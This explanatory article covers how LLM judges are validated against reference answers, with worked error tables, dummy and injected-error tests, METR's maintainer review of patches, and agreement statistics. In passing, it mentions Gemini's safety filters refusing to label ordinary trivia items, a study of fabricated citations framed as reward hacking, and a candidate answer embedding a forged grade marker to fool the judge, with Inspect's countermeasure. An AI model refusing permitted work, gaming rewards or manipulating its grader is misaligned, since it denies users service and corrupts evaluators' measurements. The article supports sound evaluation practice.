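# Validating LLM judges against reference answers, and the ceiling on benchmark scores

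## What is an LLM judge, and how can its verdicts be wrong?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A few lines of code can mark multiple-choice answers, but free-text answers have to be read, increasingly by another language model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade an answer written by another system, called the candidate answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges from nine providers and describe LLM judging as the dominant way of evaluating language models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It allows LLM judges where no program can verify an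 answer, provided that evaluators validate them against human judgements on a representative sample. Validation matters because every score depends on both the model that answers and the model that grades, and the final percentage doesn't show which of them made a mistake.

### Why string matching fails

The older method is exact match. A program lowercases the candidate answer, removes punctuation and articles, and checks whether the result is identical to a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives an example from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One question asks for an instance of a routing problem, and the accepted answers are variations on "round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is correct but scores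 zero.

Exact match can greatly understate a model's accuracy. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people with a search engine mark twelve systems' answers to 301 factual questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. More than half of all the failures of exact match were answers with the same meaning in other words. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared exact match with human marking on 400 trivia questions. The chat version of Llama-2 13B scored 0.25% (one question) by exact match and 56.5% by human marking, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 58.25% and 91.5%. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, still gave GPT-4 Turbo only 70%.

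Exact match lowers some systems' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. On 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, Sekharan and colleagues measured exact-match scores of 86.66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.21% for Claude Opus 4.6. When an LLM judge gave graded credit to non-matching answers that overlapped in meaning with a reference, Claude moved ahead, 92.81% to 91.67%. Llama 3 8B, a far smaller and older model, reached 90.94% by exact match after training on 87,000 examples from the same dataset. Some of the gain from training presumably comes from learning how the dataset's annotators phrase answers and when they expect no answer.

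A longer list of references would not always help either. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe", which has many correct answers that share no words.

### One grading call

In a grading call, a program fills a template with several pieces of text, sends the result to the judge, and extracts a grade from the reply. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a convenient example, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents each part of the call.

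The judge's prompt starts with the question, exactly as the graded system received it. The second part is the criterion, which is usually a reference answer but can be a description of what a good answer should contain. The candidate answer follows, and then instructions that give the possible grades and the reply format. Inspect's default instructions are to reason in writing and end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A pattern search then extracts the grade.

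The judge's prompt sets much of the marking policy. The prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, defines three grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted), gives worked examples of each, and requires numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) uses a very similar prompt that also tells the judge to grade only from the reference answer and the question. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) dropped the rule about significant figures and added explicit ranges to the numeric references instead. Their reference for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. They made the change after grading the same answers ten times each and reading those whose grades varied most. One of these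 answers gave an astronomer's classification rate as 180 stars per hour, while the reference was 200.

Errors can also occur when software extracts the grade from the judge's reply. A candidate answer could contain the text "GRADE: C", and the judge might repeat it while reasoning, so Inspect takes the last grade in the reply. It also surrounds each field with markers that contain a new random code, which a forged marker inside the answer cannot reproduce. Sometimes the reply contains no readable grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* excludes that answer from the average, which shrinks the sample, whereas the graders that OpenAI documents for developers give any output that is not a number a default of 0, which lowers the score. Most judges also run with some randomness, so a borderline answer can pass in one run and fail in another.

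### Reference, rubric or comparison

A judge that grades against a reference decides whether the candidate answer agrees with one already accepted as correct. This method suits questions with short, settled answers.

Grading by rubric suits longer answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge checks one by one, such as whether the answer states the dosage or mentions the main risk. The International Network's guidance uses the word slightly differently, for a set of scoring levels with explicit requirements for each. *SAGE-QA* has a scale of this second type, which runs from 1.00 for full equivalence in meaning, through a band of 0.80 to 0.94 for answers with a meaningful omission or addition, down to 0 for unrelated or contradictory answers.

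In a comparison, the judge sees two candidate answers and picks the better one. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues built 604 such pairs, each with exactly one correct answer, so a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Elsewhere, both answers may be wrong, and the judge still picks a winner. *Skewed Score* (2025) collects evidence that judges favour longer answers and answers from their own model, and that some prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

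The information a judge is given can matter more than the choice of judge. Sekharan and colleagues used one judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score 888 answers from Claude Opus 4.6 that had failed exact match on answerable questions. When the judge saw only the references and the candidate answer, 35.5% of the answers scored at least 0.95. When it saw the passage and the question but no reference, 95.3% did. No person checked the answers, so neither figure establishes how many were correct. The two prompts also measure different things, since an answer can be well supported by the passage but omit details in the reference or add others.

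### The two ways to be wrong

Thakur and colleagues illustrate their error types with one question, which is to name the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. A correct answer lists Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I, in any order.

Suppose a system replies "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". Under the study's marking rules this is wrong because "Edward" does not identify Edward VI, so a judge that accepts it makes a false acceptance. Now suppose the system names all five monarchs in full, in reverse order, with an accurate remark on each reign. The rules allow extra information if it is true, so a judge that rejects this answer makes a false rejection.

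LLM judges wrongly accept some kinds of incorrect answer more often than others. When an answer named the wrong person, such as James I instead of Henry VIII, GPT-4 Turbo as judge caught the mistake 98.3% of the time and Llama-3 70B 96.6%. When an answer was underspecified, such as just "Edward", they caught it only 33.9% and 23.3% of the time.

Comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with the truth gives a table with four cells. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, provides real numbers for this table. Two of its authors marked GPT-4o's answers by hand, using the official answers and the relevant legal texts, and compared their marks with those of an LLM judge.

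| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% (false acceptance) | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% (false rejection) | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The bottom row shows the true accuracy, θ, which is the share of the system's answers that are correct (here 72.0%). The right-hand column shows the observed score, p, which is the share that the judge accepts (here 62.1%). Although the judge and people agreed on 88.3% of answers, the score was ten points too low because false rejections outnumbered false acceptances by twelve to one. If the two errors had been equally common, p would have equalled θ, however bad the judge. Raw agreement doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, which is one reason researchers use other statistics, including agreement coefficients that correct for chance.

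Four ratios describe the judge's behaviour more fully. The symbols q1 and q0 come from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | Definition | In the legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (q1) | Share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts | 61.2 / 72.0 = 85.0% |
| Specificity (q0) | Share of truly incorrect answers that the judge rejects | 27.1 / 28.0 = 96.8% |
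| Precision of penalties | Of what the judge penalises, the share that is really wrong | 27.1 / 37.9 = 71.5% |
| Recall of penalties | Of what is really wrong, the share that the judge penalises | 27.1 / 28.0 = 96.8% |

The meaning of "precision" and "recall" depends on which class an author calls positive. The legal judge has a precision of 98.6% (61.2 / 62.1) and a recall of 85.0% if correct answers are the positive class, but a precision of 71.5% and a recall of 96.8% if wrong answers are. Thakur and colleagues use both conventions in a single paper. In their table of error types, "recall" is the share of wrong answers caught, while their general discussion of precision and recall treats correct answers as positive. From here on, precision and recall refer to penalties, with wrong content as the positive class. For whole answers, recall of penalties is the same as specificity, but the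 separate name is useful when a judge penalises individual statements inside a long answer.

The share of a judge's penalties that are deserved also depends on how often the graded system is right. If the legal judge kept its error rates but graded a system that was right 95% of the time, it would wrongly reject about 14 of every hundred answers and rightly reject about 5, so about a quarter of its penalties would be deserved.

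### Where the truth comes from

All these ratios require knowing which answers are really correct, and that knowledge usually comes from people. Lee and colleagues, for instance, define true accuracy by human judgement. They estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, which consists of answers labelled by a trusted method and also graded by the judge. They assume that the human markers agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Disputes are not rare. Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers and needed a third to decide. Krumdick and colleagues, with three annotators for each answer, discarded the 13% of cases that ended without a clear verdict. That is reasonable, but it means their judges were not tested on the hardest cases.

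Whether a judge's verdict counts as wrong depends as much on the marking rule as on the human raters. In *Beyond Case Law*, the raters tended to accept answers that were accurate but underspecified, and the judge rejected some of them. Thakur and colleagues told their raters to reject underspecified answers, and the judges accepted most of them. A judge that behaved identically in both studies would therefore look harsh in the first and lenient in the second.

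A program can label answers as correct or incorrect when the correct answer has a checkable form, such as a number or a fixed string. Krumdick and colleagues describe an earlier test of judges that used only questions of this kind. These labels are consistent and easy to produce, but they cover only the questions where a judge is least needed.

Researchers can also test a judge on answers whose quality they know in advance. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer copied word for word, which must be right, as well as "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question, which must be wrong. The score a grader gives to answers of known quality is a reference baseline. Measuring it requires no new human labels, but answers as crude as "Sure" show little about how a judge handles a plausible mistake.

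A system that gives only correct answers would ideally score 100%, but its expected score, called the score ceiling, is usually lower. Judge error lowers the ceiling because a judge rejects some correct answers. If that were the only problem, the ceiling would equal the judge's sensitivity, which is 85% in the legal example. Ambiguous questions lower the ceiling because a system can give one defensible answer while the key holds another. For example, Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators could disagree on the answer to "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain". Faulty keys lower the ceiling because the judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers in the mathematics and reasoning part of MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were incorrect or inconsistent. One of them gives an area of 0 for a triangle whose area is 3.

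## What happens when a judge grades answers already known to be right or wrong?

Suppose a judge grades 200 answers known to be correct and 200 known to be wrong. If it accepts 190 of the correct answers and rejects 160 of the wrong ones, its sensitivity (q1) is about 95% and its specificity (q0) is about 80%, at least on answers like those in the test.

A judge needs to be tested on both correct and incorrect answers, because one that accepts everything gets a perfect score on the correct ones. Both batches also need to be reasonably large. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier and an LLM judge together decided whether citations were real. On 50 citations that people had checked by hand, the pipeline was right 96% of the time, above the 90% that the researchers had required in advance. But 44 of the 50 were real, so a judge that labeled every citation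 real would have scored 88%. The difference is four citations, which could be chance (p = 0.125). Six fakes are also too few to measure specificity, because a judge that catches only 60% of fakes would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

### Copied references and the answer "Sure"

Thakur and colleagues ran such a test in their 2024 study of trivia answers. They used TriviaQA, which has 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, because people rarely disagree about how to mark it. When three people marked the same 1,200 answers, each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, so a judge that disagreed with the human marks much more than 1.5% of the time was probably at fault. Nine models answered the study's 400 questions, and eleven language models graded each answer with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

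The team then replaced these answers with dummy answers. Some were copies of the reference answer, which a perfect judge would always accept. Others were "Yes", "Sure" or the question repeated, which a perfect judge would always reject.

Most judges recognised that an answer repeating the question was a non-answer. Judges made more mistakes on "Yes" and "Sure", and many sometimes rejected even an answer copied from the reference. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, misjudged a significant number of these dummy answers, although it had agreed fairly well with people on real answers.

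Thakur and colleagues suggest an explanation but did not test it. When an answer names the wrong author, the judge can detect the mismatch by comparing it with the reference. "Sure" contains no name to compare, so the judge may lose track of what it is supposed to grade, grade the reference instead, and mark it correct. High agreement on real answers does not rule out this error, because models answering trivia questions seldom reply "Sure".

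A simple model of leniency from the same study supports this conclusion. It assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c, and in the remaining cases says "correct" with probability P_+ whatever the truth. For Llama-2 70B, the estimates are P_c = 0.66 and P_+ = 0.99. If the model holds, this judge nearly always says "correct" when it is unsure, so it wrongly accepts about 34% of wrong answers (0.34 × 0.99) and wrongly rejects well under 1% of correct ones. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates, 0.87 and 0.69, imply error rates of about 9% and 4%.

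These judges are old, and the closest recent evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells whose correctness a program could compute. With the reference answer in the prompt, Claude Opus accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Although Qwen's error rate was higher on correct answers, it still overstated accuracy because only 20.4% of the answers were correct. False rejections removed 3.4 percentage points and false acceptances added 8.2, for a reported accuracy of 25.2%.

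These answers came from real systems, so the result doesn't show how Claude Opus would grade "Sure". Agreement between judges doesn't show this either. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same verdict on 97.73% of a sample of TriviaQA answers, but three judges that all tended to mark "Sure" as correct could agree just as often. Gemini also gave no label for nearly 30% of the items, which its safety filters treated as sensitive.

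Dummy answers are probably most useful now for finding bugs in the software around the judge. If a strong model rejects answers copied from the references, the most likely cause is a simple bug, such as a template that inserts the wrong field or a reference list that is off by one row. A few hundred grading calls would reveal either one. Testing whether a judge catches plausible mistakes requires more realistic wrong answers.

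### Injecting one error by rule

One way to make a plausible wrong answer is to change one thing in a correct answer by a fixed rule. A program might swap one name for another, alter a number, add a "not" or delete a table column. The original is the known-good answer and the altered copy is the known-bad one. Since the two are otherwise identical, a difference in length or style cannot explain a difference in verdict.

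A program can also check that the change happened. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, demonstrated this on 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers. He had a script change the first number in each sentence, with a 30% chance of skipping any given sentence. It happened to skip 20, leaving those supposedly wrong sentences identical to the correct ones. Comparing each pair of strings identified all 20 and confirmed that the other 30 had changed, without model calls or human reading. If the 20 had gone unnoticed, a perfect judge would have accepted them and appeared to have a specificity of 60%.

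Comparing the altered answer with the reference shows that the two strings differ, but the altered answer could still be correct. SimpleQA Verified, for instance, accepts a range of longitudes for Lilongwe, so a rule that shifted the reference by a hundredth of a degree would produce another correct answer. The rule has to move the answer outside everything the benchmark accepts. Even then, the altered answer could be right if the reference was wrong.

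Ballı lists further limits of errors generated by rule. They can look unnatural, and they reflect their makers' ideas of what counts as wrong. They also include only the types someone thought to program, so a judge that catches every altered number may still miss a flawed argument.

The arrangement of items can also go wrong. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how far rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdicts, reports that its script alternated correct and incorrect answers in step with the rotation of prompt templates. The template therefore predicted the label, and a judge that always gave the same verdict would have seemed to strongly prefer some templates. In another part of the data, reused answers had contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly was marked wrong on nearly half the items. The paper found such faults by checking what score a rule with no understanding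 would get.

### A vendor's test with damaged tables

Reducto, a company that sells software for extracting data from documents, used injected errors to test judges of table parsing. These judges decide whether a piece of HTML, the code that describes a web page, faithfully reproduces a table in an image. *The false positive problem* (Billa, Hu and Agarwal, 2026) describes how the team obtained labels known to be correct. They converted table images from public documents to HTML with Reducto's own parser, then drew a new image from that HTML. Even if the parser misread the original, the new image matches the HTML because it was drawn from it.

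The team made 538 such pairs, and a damaged version of each with one injected error, such as a misspelled cell or a missing column. Seven models judged every pair on content, structure and formatting. All seven reported errors in some clean pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 did best where avoiding false alarms matters most, while GPT-5.6 Sol raised more than twice as many false alarms as Opus. GPT-5.6 Luna raised relatively few but missed many real errors. For example, it described the formatting as faithful when every body cell containing letters had become bold and italic.

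A judge may raise a false alarm because it reads the expected spelling into an image instead of comparing the image with the code. One image contained the misspelled heading "Pre-Primany / Primany", and the HTML reproduced it exactly. Five of the models rejected the HTML, stating that the heading in the image was "Pre-Primary / Primary". They had corrected the spelling in the image but not in the code.

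Billa and colleagues also measure success on a damaged pair in two ways. The looser measure requires the judge to fail the pair on at least one criterion, while the stricter one requires it to fail the criterion that the injected error affects. The looser measure can overstate how well a judge detects errors, because a judge that raises false alarms on 20% of clean tables would probably flag around 20% of damaged ones even if it detected none of the injected errors.

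Reducto has a commercial interest in the result. Judges of this kind grade products like its own, and a finding that the judges report errors that don't exist makes those products look better. But the company released the pairs and the prompts, so others can rerun the test.

### When a model writes the wrong answers

Most researchers who need many wrong answers ask a language model to write them, according to Ballı. These errors are more varied and natural than a swapped number, but they lack what software engineers call a test oracle, a mechanical way of deciding whether an output is correct. No rule connects the invented answer to the correct one, so no program can confirm that the answer is both wrong and plausible, as requested. It may be accidentally true or break off halfway.

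Ballı discovered this through his own mistake. He wanted to know whether judges that choose between a faithful and an invented answer do worse in Turkish than in English. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, wrote the Turkish answers. In 500 Turkish pairs, a judge called GLM chose the faithful answer about 64% of the time, against 96% on an English benchmark. Other results seemed to confirm this 32-point gap. It had already appeared in a first run of 50 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval, 60% to 68%, was far below the English figure. Technical reports on the GLM models suggested that they were trained on little Turkish. When a different model, Gemini, wrote the invented answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which looked like evidence that accuracy depends on the combination of which model writes the answers and which one judges them.

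The real cause was a five-token limit on output (a token is a word or part of a word). The code that asked judges for a one-letter verdict set this limit, which also applied when DeepSeek wrote its answers. DeepSeek's invented answers averaged 2.1 words, and none was a usable wrong answer. Of these, 81.0% were the start of a conversational filler such as "of course", 12.2% were copies of the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. With the limit raised, 98.8% of the new answers were valid, and GLM chose correctly in all 80 pairs of the rerun.

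Larger samples, replication and a controlled experiment had all made the false effect more convincing, because each of them analysed verdicts and none examined the items. Ballı found the fault by reading about twenty of them. He now recommends reading fifteen to twenty items from every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating anything. To have a probability C of seeing at least one faulty item when a share p is faulty, one has to read

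n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

items. For 99% confidence, this means 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. By the same formula, a fault in 2% of items would take about 230. Reading twenty items therefore catches a collapse like Ballı's but would easily miss a scattering of invented "errors" that happen to be true. A test set with 2% of those would make a perfect judge look as if it had a specificity of 98%, which is worse than the figure for Claude Opus on the solar-cell questions. Model-written errors are hence a poor way to measure judges that are already very accurate, unless a person checks every item.

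### Checking a judge against exact matching

When a program can mark the answers, researchers can check a judge against it on a very large scale. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) did this in *KCSAT-ML* for a benchmark of Korean university entrance mathematics graded by GPT-5. Of its 339 core problems, 227 have whole-number answers. Models had attempted those problems 95,072 times, and simple rules could extract a final answer from 70,431 of the attempts. The judge and exact matching agreed on 99.31% of these.

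Most of the 483 disagreements seem to be mistakes by the program. When a model had put its final answer in a marked box, or written only the answer, the judge and the program disagreed on 20 of 44,982 attempts. The other 463 disagreements came from looser rules, which took a number from a phrase that looked like an answer or from the last line. These rules sometimes picked an intermediate result in a long derivation, while the judge read the stated answer. Treating the program as correct throughout would have counted hundreds of errors against the judge that it probably didn't make.

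The judge was more lenient in 351 of the disagreements and stricter in 132. Park and colleagues conclude that it leans neither way. The raw counts don't really support that, but the extraction rules add so much noise that the counts don't show a bias either. The overall agreement rate also doesn't determine the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If nine in ten of the attempts had been correct, 351 false acceptances would be 5% of the incorrect attempts.

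The check also leaves out the other 112 core problems, which mostly have fractions and expressions as answers.

### METR's 47 merged patches

Known-good answers can test human graders too. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review both AI-written code and code that their own projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them which was which.

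The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source projects. A system writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and an automated grader tests it. A patch can pass the tests and still be something no maintainer would want, because it is clumsy, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR wanted to know how often that happens.

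METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which account for 95 of the 500 problems. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, mixed with 47 "golden" patches, the human-written solutions that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They did not have the automatic checks that usually run alongside a review, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

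METR sent the maintainers only the AI patches that had passed the automated grader and counted the rest as rejected. Counting them this way is safe only if the grader rarely fails good patches. In a side check of 31 failed patches for 27 problems, the grader had rejected valid work on one problem.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches. All the golden patches had been good enough to merge at the time and pass the automated grader, so 68% is a baseline for the human reviewers. Most of the rejected patches were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the golden patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of the patches were rated 80% or higher. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about final polish, on which competent reviewers can easily differ.

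To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

34% / 68% = 50%.

The automated grader accepts all the golden patches, so dividing its scores by its golden-patch acceptance rate leaves them unchanged. Its scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' patches and the maintainers about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%.

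METR gives the adjusted gap a standard error of 2.7 points, but states that this leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline itself. With 47 patches, that uncertainty is considerable. The standard error of a proportion r measured on n items is √(r(1 − r)/n), which here is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

A 95% interval for the baseline therefore runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's example of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The baseline's relative error of 10% adds about 3.3 points of standard error to an average adjusted score of 33. If the two sources of error are independent, the standard error of the gap rises from 2.7 to about 4.3 points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 16 to 33 points.

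The main finding still holds, because the gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, far below any value consistent with the results from the 47 patches. The size of the gap is much less certain, and the formula understates that uncertainty because four reviewers supplied all the verdicts. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. To save time, METR had the maintainers review only half of the golden patches. Reviewing all 95 would have cut the baseline's standard error to about 4.8 points.

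When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, adjusted scores were still about half the grader's. METR also estimated how long a task, in human working time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes using the grader's scores and 8 minutes using the maintainers', but the benchmark's range of tasks is too narrow for precise estimates. There was weaker evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the grader's, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because each had only one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to a review.

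### When dividing by a baseline is fair

Dividing by the baseline gives the true rate only if the grader accepts good candidate answers exactly as often as it accepts the references and never accepts a bad one.

The conditions nearly hold for the legal judge from the previous section. It accepted 62.1% of the answers and had a sensitivity of 85.0%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 73.1%, slightly above the true accuracy of 72.0% because the judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers. The error grows with more false acceptances, especially for weak systems. Suppose METR's reviewers accepted 10% of bad patches. A system that never wrote a good patch would then score 10%, and the division would raise that to almost 15%. Measuring a second baseline on known-bad answers makes it possible to correct for both kinds of error.

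Unrepresentative references cause a different problem. If the legal judge had been given word-for-word copies of the reference answers and accepted them all, the baseline would have been 100%, and dividing by it would have left the score ten points too low. Copied references are the easiest correct answers to recognize. The calculation should use the acceptance rate for correct answers in the candidates' own words, with their usual length, hedging and odd formatting. METR's references are closer to the candidates, since both are patches for the same problems, but people wrote the references and models wrote the candidates.

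Graders may also recognise the references. METR points out that its golden patches had long been part of the projects, so a maintainer might have remembered one. That would raise the baseline and lower the adjusted AI scores. If reviewers with no memory of the patches would have accepted only 60% of them, a raw score of 34% should become 57% instead of 50%. The maintainers might also have recognised AI patches by their style and judged them more harshly, which would have widened the gap between golden and AI patches further.

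A related difficulty arises when the people who supply the reference answers helped to make the test. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,200 questions about physical tasks shown on video, such as what must be true before an action can succeed. Half the tasks are multiple choice, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other half against a rubric and a reference answer. Ten experts answered 120 questions each and scored 86.97 out of 100 overall. The best model, which the researchers trained themselves, scored 45.28, and GPT-6 Astra scored 43.04.

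The best model's score is 52% of the experts' score, but Lu and colleagues caution against treating the difference as a measured gap in ability. Their experts came from the team that developed the tasks and rubrics, so they knew what kind of answer the benchmark rewards. Outside experts might well have scored lower. Each question also had only one expert answer.

The 13 points the experts lost don't measure the judge's errors, because the experts lost about 14 points on the multiple-choice tasks, which involved no judge, and about 12 on the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol graded. Expert mistakes, unclear questions and faulty answer keys could all have contributed, and a single baseline can't separate their effects.

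The case for division fails when candidates outscore the references. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2026, consists of 525 conversations with clinicians. The system writes the next reply, which is scored on a rubric that physicians wrote for that case, with an adjustment for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Physicians with unlimited time and internet access also wrote replies, which scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 in its basic form and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians.

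| Benchmark | Source of the references | Reference baseline | Candidate score | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, human review | Patches that the projects had merged | 68% | 34% (METR's example) | 50% |
| Lu and colleagues' planning benchmark | Experts from the project team | 86.97 | 45.28 (best model) | 52% |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 43.7 | 59.0 (best system) | 135% |

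A score cannot be 135% of what is achievable. METR's golden patches were good by an independent standard, since the projects had merged them, so a rejection was evidence about the reviewers. Nobody had established that the physicians' replies were complete or correct, so their score of 43.7 mixes real omissions with any faults in the rubrics and grading. It does not show what a flawless reply would score.

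The choice of cases makes the figure even harder to interpret. Becker's Physician Leadership notes in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. This selection should lower the models' scores, but its effect on the physicians' scores is unclear. OpenAI also built the benchmark it used to compare its products with those of its competitors.

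Anyone who follows medical guidelines may be unable to earn some of the missing points. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, used a language model and manual checks to compare the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with the relevant guidelines. It excluded 150 criteria on matters such as formatting. Of the remaining 985, 28 contradicted the guideline and 67 had no basis in it. A physician could lose points on those 28 for giving the right advice, but they make up less than 3% of the clinical criteria, far too few to explain a score of 43.7.

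The physicians' result is still a useful comparison for the models' scores. Models had already outscored physicians on the first version of HealthBench in 2025, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. To find the ceiling, independent specialists would have to check and correct replies until they found no more errors, and those replies would then be graded in the same way as all the others.

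## Which statistic shows that a judge can be trusted?

After a judge has graded answers of known quality, researchers usually summarise the results in a single statistic. They have many to choose from, and which of two judges looks better can depend on the statistic used. The choice matters because some uses of a judge require an accurate score for each system, while others only require the systems to be in the right order.

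The legal judge from *Beyond Case Law* is a good test case because it does well on most statistics even though its score is ten points off. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers to questions about Korean fire-safety regulations.

### Six statistics from one table

The four cells of the judge's table are a (correct and accepted, 61.2%), b (incorrect but accepted, 0.9%), c (correct but rejected, 10.8%) and d (incorrect and rejected, 27.1%). The common summary statistics combine these four numbers, some through the judge's sensitivity (q1 = 85.0%) and specificity (q0 = 96.8%).

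| Statistic | Formula | Legal judge | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | a + d | 88.3% | Which kind of error is more common, and how much agreement is due to chance |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.91 | How many wrong answers the judge correctly rejects |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.74 | How far the value depends on the mix of right and wrong answers |
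| Scott's pi | As kappa, with a different estimate of chance | 0.74 | The same |
| Balanced accuracy | (q1 + q0) / 2 | 0.91 | Which of the two error rates is higher |
| Youden's J | q0 + q1 − 1 | 0.82 | The same |

None of these values shows that the judge reports 62.1% when the true accuracy is 72.0%, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out in the score but both count against the judge in the statistics. Percent agreement does limit how far off the score can be, since wrong verdicts on 11.7% of the answers can move it by at most 11.7 points. *Beyond Case Law* found that in many false rejections, the official answer was short and GPT-4o penalised an answer for giving more detail.

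F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The version in the table treats correct answers as the positive class. If wrong answers are the positive class, the formula becomes 2d / (2d + b + c) and the same judge gets 0.82.

Percent agreement and F1 can also be high for a judge that does nothing useful. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time. A judge that accepts every answer would have 95% agreement and an F1 of 0.97. The legal judge, with its error rates unchanged, would score lower, at 85.6% and 0.92, even though it would catch nearly all the system's mistakes and the other judge would catch none.

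### Correcting for chance

Two raters who gave out verdicts at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa estimates this chance agreement from how often each rater accepts an answer. In the legal example, people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%, so

chance = 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 0.553

kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

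Scott's pi instead assumes that both raters accept answers at the same underlying rate, estimated as the average of their observed rates. That average is 67.05% here, so chance agreement is 0.6705² + 0.3295² = 0.558 and pi is 0.735, compared with 0.738 for kappa.

Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their study and then switched to pi. They objected that kappa's estimate of chance agreement already allows for one rater being stricter than the other, although the statistic should detect that difference too. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) describes the same property, which gives raters with very different acceptance rates a higher kappa than raters with similar ones. The objection is sound, but a difference of 0.003 is too small to affect the assessment of the legal judge.

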